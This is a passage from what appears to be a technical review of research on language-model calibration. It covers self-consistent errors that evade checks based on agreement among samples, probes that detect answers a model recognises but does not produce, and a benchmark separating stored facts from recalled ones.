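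Assistant models were often overconfident. The theory doesn't imply that they will be well calibrated, since much of their later training rewards preferred or correct responses instead of accurate text prediction. Most people use assistant models, so the good calibration of base models is of limited use to them.

### Self-consistent errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that can't be detected by checking whether samples agree. For each question, they took the greedy answer and 15 samples at T = 0.5. If the greedy answer was wrong and all 15 samples had the same meaning, they called it a self-consistent error. They called any other wrong greedy answer an inconsistent error.

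The low temperature makes this definition easier to meet. If a one-token wrong answer has probability 0.9 at T = 1 and a single rival, the chance that all 15 samples give it is 21% at T = 1 but 83% at T = 0.5. Some of these errors would therefore show disagreement at T = 1.

The researchers counted both kinds of error in nine assistant models, five from the Qwen2.5 family (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four from the Llama 3 family (1 to 70 billion). They used TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Suppose a small model makes 400 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors, and a large one makes 100 of each. The large model is much more accurate, but checking for agreement would miss 50% of its errors, compared with 20% of the small model's.

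They then tested four types of error detector on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The first used the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the second P(True), the third semantic entropy from ten samples, and the fourth a probe. Each detector had to separate right answers from self-consistent errors in one test and from inconsistent errors in another. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the four models and two datasets:

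| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| The same, plus a second model | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| The same, plus a second model | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy went from one of the best detectors to slightly worse than guessing, because repeated errors have low entropy, as right answers usually do. The other rows are more informative, because those detectors did worse on self-consistent errors even though they don't measure agreement. Even the model's activations look more like those for a right answer when the error is one it repeats.

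The researchers' remedy was to add evidence from a second model, the verifier. The verifier reads the question and the first model's answer, and a second probe learns from its activations to predict whether the answer is wrong. The final score combines the two probes:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × verifier's probe

The method relies on different models tending to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. The verifier doesn't have to generate any text, so checking an answer takes much less computation than sampling ten more. The weight λ was chosen by testing values on separate data.

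The second model raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors by 0.08 when the probes were trained on the other dataset, and by 0.06 when they were trained on the same one. Much of the gain may come from using a stronger model. For answers from Qwen2.5 7B to SciQ questions, the model's own probe scored 0.825. Adding Llama 3.1 70B raised this to 0.879, but the Llama probe alone reached 0.874. With Qwen2.5 72B as the verifier, the best λ was 1, so the first model's activations contributed nothing. But a second model can evidently help even when it isn't stronger. Adding Llama 3.2 3B raised the score from 0.825 to 0.845, although its probe alone scored lower than Qwen2.5 7B's.

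### Frontier models on financial questions

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) looks for the same problem in two much stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It uses 200 questions from each of four datasets. Three contain multiple-choice questions from professional finance exams, and the fourth, FinQA, requires calculations from financial tables.

They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text. Each kind of change produced three variants, which gave four answers including the one to the original question. For multiple choice, they scored the consistency of the n answers as

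consistency = 1 − H / log n

where H is the entropy of the answers. The score is 1 if all the answers match and 0 if all differ.

| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 19,579 | 1,213 | 94.2% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 66.3% |

The paper's main finding is that 60% of the errors (1,213 of 2,014) had a consistency of 0.8 or more. Rewording accounts for only 165 of these, and the other nine kinds of change account for the rest. The share of errors this consistent ranged from 48% on the easiest exam to 83% on FinQA.

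The 60% figure is the share of errors that were consistent, not the share of consistent answers that were wrong, which was only 5.8%. About 90% of all the observations had high consistency, so a score unrelated to correctness would have put about 90% of the errors in that group too. Keeping only the consistent answers lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8% but left most of the errors in place.

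The researchers also argue that the result is robust because it barely changes as the threshold rises from 0.6 to 1. For multiple-choice questions, this follows from the formula. If only three of four sampled answers match, the score is 0.59, so every threshold from 0.6 to 1 requires all four to match. There is also less independent evidence than the counts suggest, since the 23,170 observations come from only 800 questions.

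### How much agreement should change one's mind

A high share of right answers among those with high agreement may only mean that the questions were easy. Bayes' rule separates the two effects:

odds of being right, given high agreement = overall odds of being right × P(high agreement | right) / P(high agreement | wrong)

The fraction at the end measures the strength of the evidence. It is 1 if high agreement is as common for wrong answers as for right ones. In the financial study, 92.5% of right answers and 60.2% of wrong ones had high consistency, so the fraction is about 1.5.

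*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) gives figures for much harder questions. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course drew 50 samples per question at T = 1 from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. One test was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. In the table, high agreement means 0.8 or more.

| Model and questions | Right overall | Right with high agreement | Strength of evidence |
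|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | 91% | 94% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA Diamond | 48% | 52% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with reasoning, GPQA Diamond | 58% | 72% | 1.9 |

GPT-4.1 had high agreement on 77% of its results and was wrong in 48% of those cases. Its agreement was high so often that it was little help in judging any particular answer. The smaller model's samples differed more often, which made its agreement more informative. Across all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, the rank correlation between agreement and the correctness of the most common answer was modest, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59.

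A small follow-up with newer models gave similar results. With ten samples on each of 48 questions, high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agreement is evidence of correctness, but these results suggest that the evidence is often weak, and not necessarily stronger when the model is more consistent.

### Why models agree on answers they don't know

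Some apparent self-consistent errors are grading mistakes. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), automatic grading marked 52 of 61 consistent results on hard tasks as wrong, but about 30% of those 52 were right answers in a different form. Gold answers can be wrong too. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions had problems such as ambiguity or conflicting sources. If a model is truly wrong on 5% of questions, such problems could account for a third of its apparent errors. So it makes sense to check the gold answer before looking for a cause in the model.

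#### Common misconceptions

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that training text inevitably contains errors and half-truths. If most of the text about a subject repeats the same mistake, a model that predicts text well will repeat it. Nakkiran and colleagues expect even base models to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, although they didn't test this.

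Asking a different model may not reveal a repeated error, because that model may have learned the same mistake. Ding found 15 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, and on ten of them they chose the same wrong option. The models' general preferences for certain options would have produced a match only 31% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that their two models were both consistently wrong about 3.5 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, though some of this must be because some questions are hard for both models.

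These results seem to conflict with the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues reported. But Tan and colleagues didn't report how much overlap to expect by chance, and two models are less likely to give the same wrong answer when there is no short list of options. The choice of models probably matters too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studies models that judge other models' responses, found a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between those of leading and open-weight models. A very different model is therefore a better check than a close competitor, but only a reliable outside source can rule out a misconception that both models share.

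#### Default guesses

A model may also have a favourite answer for a whole category of questions. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name a tree, eight times each, and 95% of the answers were "oak". Any tree would have been correct, so the agreement reflects a shared habit and doesn't show how many trees the models know. These habits are hard to predict from word frequency. The favourite had the highest word frequency of the answers given in only 14 of 96 categories.

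A model's default answer to a factual question can look like knowledge. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that says Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden. The model may have learned where Lindgren was born, or it may be guessing from her Swedish-sounding name.

One check is to ask the same question about an invented person with a similar name. If the model answers "Sweden" 28 times out of 30 for the invented person, then the same answer 30 times out of 30 for Lindgren is poor evidence that it remembers her birthplace. It may still know the fact, so the next step is to ask for something it can't guess from her name, such as the town. A model that consistently answers "Vimmerby" almost certainly knows where she was born.

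#### Answer format

In multiple-choice tests, a model may favour a position in the list. Ding gave two models 48 GPQA questions with the answer options in the original order and in two random orders. After shuffling, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer fell from 50% to 29%, and that answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions. For GPT-4.1, accuracy fell from 46% to 39%, and the content stayed the same on 56%. With so few questions, the drops in accuracy are uncertain, but the answers changed often enough to give good reason not to trust agreement on a letter.

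The check is to shuffle the options before every sample and measure agreement on the content of the chosen option. A model that always picks C will then spread its answers across all the options. Open questions need a similar check if the prompt demands a particular output format. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports 144 cases in which a model had an unusual favourite answer, such as gouda when asked to name a cheese. In 76 of them, asking for the answer in JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs, significantly changed the distribution of answers. Sampling in both plain text and the required format would reveal this.

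#### Training that narrows the distribution

Training a model as an assistant can concentrate its probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their assistant versions on 22,267 factual questions. They counted wrong greedy answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The base models gave between 38 and 104 such answers each, and the assistant versions between 560 and 2,061. For each of the assistant versions' confident errors, they drew ten more samples at T = 0.7, and in 68.4% of cases all ten gave the same wrong answer.

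Part of the increase comes from the chat format. But in a separate comparison of three model pairs, the assistant versions still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models when both received the same plain prompts, so most of the remaining difference must come from the training.

Reasoning can also make errors more uniform. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, drawing eight samples per problem. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. When a reasoning model's samples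 agree, the answer may therefore be more likely to be right, even though the model's remaining errors are harder to spot.

If the assistant's base model is available, an experimenter can ask it the same question, with a few worked examples in the prompt. Suppose the assistant gives the same answer in all 30 samples, while the base model gives that answer in 12 of 30 and several different answers in the rest. The assistant's consistency then probably comes from its later training, and the base model's rate of 0.4 is the better estimate of the chance that the answer is right.

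Companies rarely release the base versions of their commercial models. For these models, the best available check is to grade a small sample of answers before relying on agreement in a new subject, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. If 12 of 200 high-agreement answers are wrong, the Wilson interval puts their error rate between 3% and 10%.

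## When no sample is correct: answers the model recognises but does not produce

If a model answers a question wrongly in all 1,000 samples, its correct rate is probably below 0.003. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues argue that the model sometimes knows the answer anyway. They added the correct answer to a list of the model's own wrong answers and used a probe to score each one from the model's activations. The correct answer scored highest on about one in six of the questions that the model never got right.

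### Knowledge as a ranking

To apply their ranking definition of knowledge, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and count how often the correct answer scores higher:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

This K is not the number of samples, which is often also called K. Different phrasings of the correct answer count separately, so a model that recognises "New York City" but not "NYC" gets some pairs wrong. A score unrelated to correctness would give a K of about 0.5 on average. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if the score ranks every pair correctly and 0 otherwise.

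K resembles AUROC, but researchers usually compute AUROC over a whole test, so a score can do well just by being higher on easy questions. K avoids this by comparing only answers to the same question.

An external score uses only the probabilities the model outputs. An internal score can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if, averaged over those facts,

K (internal score) > K (best external score) + Δ

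where Δ is large enough to rule out chance. A single internal score is enough to show hidden knowledge, but it has to beat every possible external score, and nobody can test them all.

### The experiment

Gekhman and colleagues tested three open assistant models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on about 1,700 questions each. They wanted questions with one clear answer that was hard to guess, so they kept only four of the 24 kinds they considered: who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, and which label represents a musician. They excluded questions about professions and countries because the answers were too easy to guess, and questions about birthplaces because a city and a country can both be right.

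The candidate answers for each question were the greedy answer and 1,000 samples at T = 1, plus the gold answer if it hadn't appeared among them, which happened on 64% of the questions. Qwen2.5 14B judged the answers against the gold answer. Exact match alone would have missed 60% to 81% of the correct answers, depending on the kind of question.

The three external scores were the answer's probability P(a | q), a length-adjusted version of it, and P(True). The length-adjusted score is P(a | q)^(1/n) for an answer of n tokens, so a long answer doesn't score lower merely because its probability is a product of more token probabilities. Having the model write its confidence as a number worked poorly.

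The internal score came from a linear probe:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations at one layer after the model has read the question and a candidate answer. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The researchers trained a probe for every layer and kept the one that did best on a separate set of questions.

They trained the probes on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. For each question, the greedy answer was the correct example. For the wrong example, they sampled 200 answers at a temperature of 2 and picked a wrong one at random.

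The probe has to learn how activations differ between a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so it was trained on questions the model could answer. If the model has no information about who wrote a book, its activations probably won't differ in any useful way between the real author and someone else, and the probe would learn from noise.

This choice means that the correct examples are all answers the model is likely to give, and many of the wrong ones are unlikely, so a probe could learn just to measure probability. But such a probe would do no better than P(a | q), and it would rank an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples near the bottom. The training method therefore can't easily explain the paper's most surprising result.

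### The Volvo bus

The earlier question about which company produces the Volvo B58 shows how the scores can differ. The list has two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B:

| Candidate | Correct | Probability | Length-adjusted | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
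| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

By probability, "Volvo" scores above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores above none, so K is 3/8. Adjusting for length moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which lowers K to 2/8. With P(True), "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group" and scores above the other three wrong answers, while "Volvo" scores above two. Ties don't count, so K is 5/8.

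Only the exact gold form was missing from the samples. They did include "Volvo", which would satisfy most people who asked the question, and this weakens the case as an example of an unsampled answer. It is better evidence that a model can rate an answer highly when asked about it and still almost never produce it. P(True) is an output probability, yet "Volvo Buses" tied for the highest P(True) score.

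### What the probe found

The probe had a higher average K than all three external scores for every combination of model and kind of question. Its average advantage over the best external score was 40% in relative terms, equivalent to, for example, a K of 0.70 instead of 0.50. The advantage was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller test with 200 samples per question, it was 12.5% for the larger Qwen3 32B.

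P(True) was the best external score in every case. Llama's gap is small because of it, and without it Llama would have seemed to have far more hidden knowledge. The measured amount of hidden knowledge therefore depends on which external scores the researchers tried.

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the model never produced a correct answer but the probe ranked the gold answer above every wrong one. A random ranking would rarely do this, because the lists of answers were long. For the marriage questions, the three models gave about 315,000 distinct answers, or more than 200 per question.

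Gekhman and colleagues also give a stricter figure of 7.2%, which counts only questions where the gold answer had a probability below 0.01. This condition should exclude almost no questions, since an answer with probability 0.01 has only a 0.004% chance of never appearing in 1,000 draws. The two figures probably differ for some other reason, such as how the researchers averaged them.

Whether a correct answer counts as "never produced" also depends on the judge. People found no correct answers among the 540 rejected answers they checked, but the judge's error rate on rejected answers could still be as high as about 0.55%. On the marriage questions, the judge rejected about 311,000 answers, and the researchers estimate that only about 3,400 answers were correct. At an error rate of 0.55%, the judge would have missed another 1,700, or a third of all the correct answers. The true rate is probably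 much lower, because most rejected answers name a plainly different person, but 540 answers are too few to confirm that.

### Choosing an answer with the probe

If a probe can recognise correct answers, one might sample many answers and return the one the probe scores highest. The researchers tried this with all 1,000 samples. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| How the answer was chosen | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
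|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Random sample | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Majority vote | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable sample | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, gold answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

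The probe beat majority voting by only 1.7 points on average, even with 1,000 samples to choose from. Adding the gold answer to the list raised the average to 32.0%. This is not a usable method, since it requires the answer in advance, but it shows how much the models lose by never producing some of the answers that the probe would pick.

Gemma had the largest gap in K and gained the least from the probe. This is possible because K counts every pair, while choosing an answer depends only on which one comes first. Gekhman and colleagues give an example with two correct and three wrong answers. If one correct answer comes first and the other last, the choice is right but K is only 3/6. If a wrong answer comes first, followed by both correct ones, the choice is wrong but K is 4/6. (The paper divides by ten instead of six, which doesn't affect the point.)

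The table also shows a more common problem than hidden knowledge. Greedy decoding was right on 21% of the questions, and on about another 23% it was wrong but at least one of the 1,000 samples was right. Those facts resemble the WeaklyKnown category in SliCK. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* reports that when a model gives a wrong or "unsure" answer, the correct one is often among its high-probability candidates, and it proposes a measure called Hits@k to count such cases. An experimenter can find these facts from the output probabilities alone, whereas sampling does not find the 9% at all.

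Gekhman and colleagues suggest that a model may fail to produce answers it recognises because assistant training narrows its output, making previously plausible answers less likely. The training could also favour fluent answers over accurate ones. If training is the cause, the missing answers should appear more often in samples from the base versions, but the study tested only assistant models. Another possibility is that the model fails to recall the answer, which rewording the question might fix.

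### Does the probe reveal knowledge or add it?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it could learn facts from them instead of reading them from the model. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues used training and test questions with no subjects or answers in common. They also trained six classifiers on the text of the questions and answers, without the model's inner layers. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, these classifiers scored between 49.1% and 50.9%, no better than guessing. The probe scored 64.0% with Qwen3 32B.

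This is good evidence that the probe didn't just memorise facts, but it doesn't show that the probe detects the link between a question and its answer. The gold answers come from Wikidata, so they are names of real authors, companies and musicians. When a model knows little about a book, many of its answers may be invented names or people who never wrote anything. A probe that detected real authors would often put the gold answer first, even without information about who wrote that book. The text classifiers couldn't have detected this, because the spelling of an unfamiliar name doesn't show whether it belongs to an author.

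In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3 0.6B whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises, and trained probes to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. The probe had an AUROC of 0.962 with the premises in the prompt and still reached 0.817 without them, even though validity can't be judged without the premises. Most of the invalid conclusions were negated versions of valid ones, and the negation made them look implausible by themselves, so the probe could identify many of them without testing whether they followed from the premises.

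The effect nearly disappeared when the invalid conclusion was a grammatical sentence with the same words in different roles. In that case, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the probe also picked up something about the logic. Factual questions need a similar check. An experimenter could have the model read each candidate answer after a different question of the same kind. If the gold answer still ranked first, the probe would be responding to the name alone. The experimenter could also add wrong answers that the model had never produced, such as writers of other books, and count how often one of them ranked first.

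*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares a probe with answer frequency as ways of choosing between answers to the same question. The test used ten samples per question and only questions with both right and wrong samples. The probe ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than chance, but ranking by frequency worked about as well. The probe's better score across the whole test came mainly from differences between questions, which K excludes. This fits the probe's small advantage over majority voting in *Inside-Out*. The comparison doesn't apply to unsampled answers, though, because they all have a frequency of zero.

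*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a test on a model that runs the same layers several times. Given four samples for each of 39 questions, a probe chose a correct answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only visible features, such as length and whether the answer was complete, succeeded 35 times. On a second set of 32 questions, where every sample contained a readable answer, the probe succeeded 27 times and the visible features 24 times, too small a difference to be sure that the probe was better. Answers that are short names offer fewer such clues than long solutions, and the text classifiers in *Inside-Out* found none that helped.

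### Would a better external score close the gap?

Villuri and colleagues challenge the idea of hidden knowledge more directly. In their main test, Qwen3 0.6B judged 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, and answered YES every time. Its accuracy was therefore 50%, while a probe had an AUROC of 0.964. This looks like a clear case of knowledge that the model doesn't express.

But the researchers also subtracted the model's raw score for NO from its raw score for YES. Without any training, this difference was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887. The model always answered YES because the difference was positive in every case. When the researchers moved the dividing line from zero to a value fitted on other problems, accuracy rose to 81.0%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, raising accuracy to 81.4%.

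| AUROC on the logic problems | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES–NO difference | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe added almost nothing for the larger models. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities.

That goes too far as a verdict on *Inside-Out*. If d is the difference between the raw scores for "correct" and "incorrect", then

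P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

so P(True) rises whenever d does, and both rank the candidates in the same order. Gekhman and colleagues had therefore already included this baseline, and the probe beat it. Moving the dividing line would turn some of the model's "correct" verdicts into "incorrect", but it wouldn't change K, which depends only on the order.

Another result from Villuri and colleagues is more worrying for *Inside-Out*. They tried arbitrary labels, telling the model to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. With one order of the options, the AUROC for Qwen3 4B fell to 0.03, so the model ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. *Inside-Out* also used letters for its P(True) scores, with "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. This assignment is more natural, and P(True) clearly worked to some extent. But if Gemma or Mistral handled the letters badly,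 their P(True) scores were too low and some of the reported hidden knowledge is an artefact of the prompt.

The comparison also favours the probe because the researchers fitted it to 2,000 labelled questions but used the external scores without any fitting. They asked for P(True) without worked examples and without showing the model its other samples, although Kadavath and colleagues had found that both could help. A fairer test would use the same 2,000 questions to fit a weighted combination of external scores from several prompts. The 57% advantage might well survive this test, but I'm less confident that the 14% for Llama or the 12.5% for Qwen would.

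### What the activations represent

The probe may be detecting something other than truth, even if no external score can match it. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned about the subject. For example, a model that has often seen Barack Obama's name near "Chicago" can use that association to answer correctly that he taught there, or wrongly that he was born there. Its activations may look much the same in both cases.

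Researchers tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 12,293 facts. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model from using the subject's name when it chose its next token, and measured how much its output probabilities changed. They classed the error as based on an association if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. About 16% of Llama's errors met this criterion. Existing detectors separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the other errors.

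These detectors compared answers to different questions, so the result doesn't directly apply to K. "BMW" is probably an error of this kind, since B58 is the name of a BMW engine, and the probe still ranked it below both correct answers. But the same argument leads to another possible reading of the 9%. A probe that measured how strongly a model connects two names would give a high score to a person's spouse, but also to a sibling or a business partner. If that is why the gold answer came first, the model has stored a connection between two people but not necessarily that they are married. Adding the names of relatives and colleagues to the list would show whether the probe detects the marriage or only a connection.

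Studies disagree about how well truth probes generalise beyond their training data. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that they generalise well to logically transformed statements and to question answering. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports limited transfer and concludes that probes with only two labels partly track patterns that merely correlate with truth. This disagreement matters less for *Inside-Out* than for a general lie detector, because *Inside-Out* trained and tested its probe on the same four kinds of question.

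The result could still depend on wording, because the full definition of K averages over every way of asking a question and Gekhman and colleagues used only one to save computation. According to *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), probes get worse at separating true from false statements as the wording moves away from what the model saw in training. P(True) gets worse faster, with a slope of −0.64 compared with −0.43 for a linear probe. Testing many wordings would therefore probably lower K for both scores without removing the probe's advantage.

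*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) raises a different objection, that earlier probing research mostly used artificial statements instead of claims the models had made themselves. *Inside-Out* largely avoids this problem because nearly all of its candidates are the model's own answers. But for the 9%, the candidate that matters most is the gold answer, which the experimenter had to supply.

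### Recognising and knowing

Gekhman and colleagues compare their finding to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, and people do often recognise a name they couldn't recall. But recognising an answer takes less information than producing it. Picking one person from a list of 200 takes about 8 yes-or-no decisions, while picking one from the world's 8.2 billion people takes about 33. A model could have enough information about a marriage to pick the spouse from the list, but far too little to produce the name itself. The list is harder than a random one because its wrong answers are those the model is most likely to give, but someone else still had to add the correct name.

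Multiple-choice questions make this easier to study because the model is shown every option. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two probes on the same activations, one trained to predict the right option and the other to predict the option the model will choose. The second was often more than 90% accurate, and the two frequently predicted different options. This supports the idea that a model's activations can contain evidence for one answer while the model gives another, but it doesn't show that the model could have produced the right answer without seeing it.

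Some researchers already use probes as a routine measure of knowledge. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces what models learn from their training data, measures how much a model retains by averaging the probe scores of the correct answers. This average leaves out the comparison with wrong answers, so it loses the main advantage of K. On the Volvo question, the two correct answers average 0.27, which suggests that the model has retained little, even though the probe ranked all eight pairs correctly. A probe that gave every answer 0.9 would have a much higher average, even though it couldn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

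Whether recognition should count as knowledge depends on the purpose of the test. A model that recognises an author's name but never produces it is no use to someone who wants to know who wrote a book. But for someone checking that a model holds no private information about a patient, 1,000 samples without the patient's name are weak reassurance. The name may still appear under other conditions, and anyone who already suspects the right name can ask the model to confirm it.

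## When no sample is correct: changing the wording or letting the model reason

A correct rate of zero applies only to the prompt and way of answering that were tested. An experimenter can change either one without access to the model's activations, by rewording the question or by letting the model reason (write intermediate text before its final answer). If the right answer then appears reliably, the model probably had the fact stored but failed to recall it in the original test.

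Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark, WikiProfile, around this difference between storing a fact and recalling it. It has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

### Storing a fact and recalling it

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Two of the ten questions test whether a model has stored this. In one, the model continues the opening of the Wikipedia article, which is cut off just before Paterson's name. The other uses the same passage but ends with a question asking who the bassist was.

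Four more questions test recall without the passage. Two are direct, giving the band and asking for the bassist, and two are reversed. In each pair, one question is worded like the article and the other uses everyday language. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

The researchers drew eight responses per question at T = 1 from 13 models made by Google and OpenAI, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade them. The grade for a question is

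g = correct / (correct + incorrect)

which leaves out refusals and partly correct answers. A fact counts as encoded if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage tests. It counts as known if g is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. The models took the storage tests without reasoning, so that they couldn't work out the answer from other facts, and took the recall questions both with and without it. The results place each fact in one of five profiles:

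| Profile | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

Suppose a model completes the Love and Money passage correctly in seven of eight responses, so the fact is encoded. Without reasoning, it names the bassist in six of eight responses to one direct question and five of eight to the other, but it names the band in only one of eight responses to one reversed question and none to the other, so the fact is not known. If reasoning raises all four counts to at least five, the profile is recall with thinking. If one reversed question reaches only four, the profile is recall failure, even though the model usually names the bassist.

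If the model had failed both storage tests, a correct answer with reasoning would count as inference without encoding, and a wrong answer with reasoning would count as an encoding failure. An experimenter who had asked only the reversed question and got no correct responses couldn't have distinguished any of these cases.

### How much models store and recall

The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for five of the models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the strongest models when the researchers ran the test.

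| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Inference without encoding | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 had encoded 95%. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With reasoning, these figures fell to 11% and 12%. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly, but no more than about 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Models that reasoned only because the prompt told them to recovered a smaller share, about 34% for GPT-4.1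 and 21% for Gemma 3 27B, based on the table.

Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tests, but it must pass all four to count as knowing it. Suppose a model passes each question with probability 0.9, whether or not it sees the passage. If the results are independent, it will have encoded 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and know 0.9⁴ = 66%. These figures are close to GPT-5's, even though the passage makes no difference here. Real results aren't independent, because a model that can answer one wording can often answer the other, so the example exaggerates the effect.

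On the direct questions alone, GPT-5 knew 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. The remaining 17% is a better guide than "fails to recall a third of the facts" to how often an ordinary question will fail to get a fact the model has stored. That phrase also doesn't mean the model never produces a third of the answers.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

To see which facts are hard to recall, the researchers compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. But it directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. Reasoning added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

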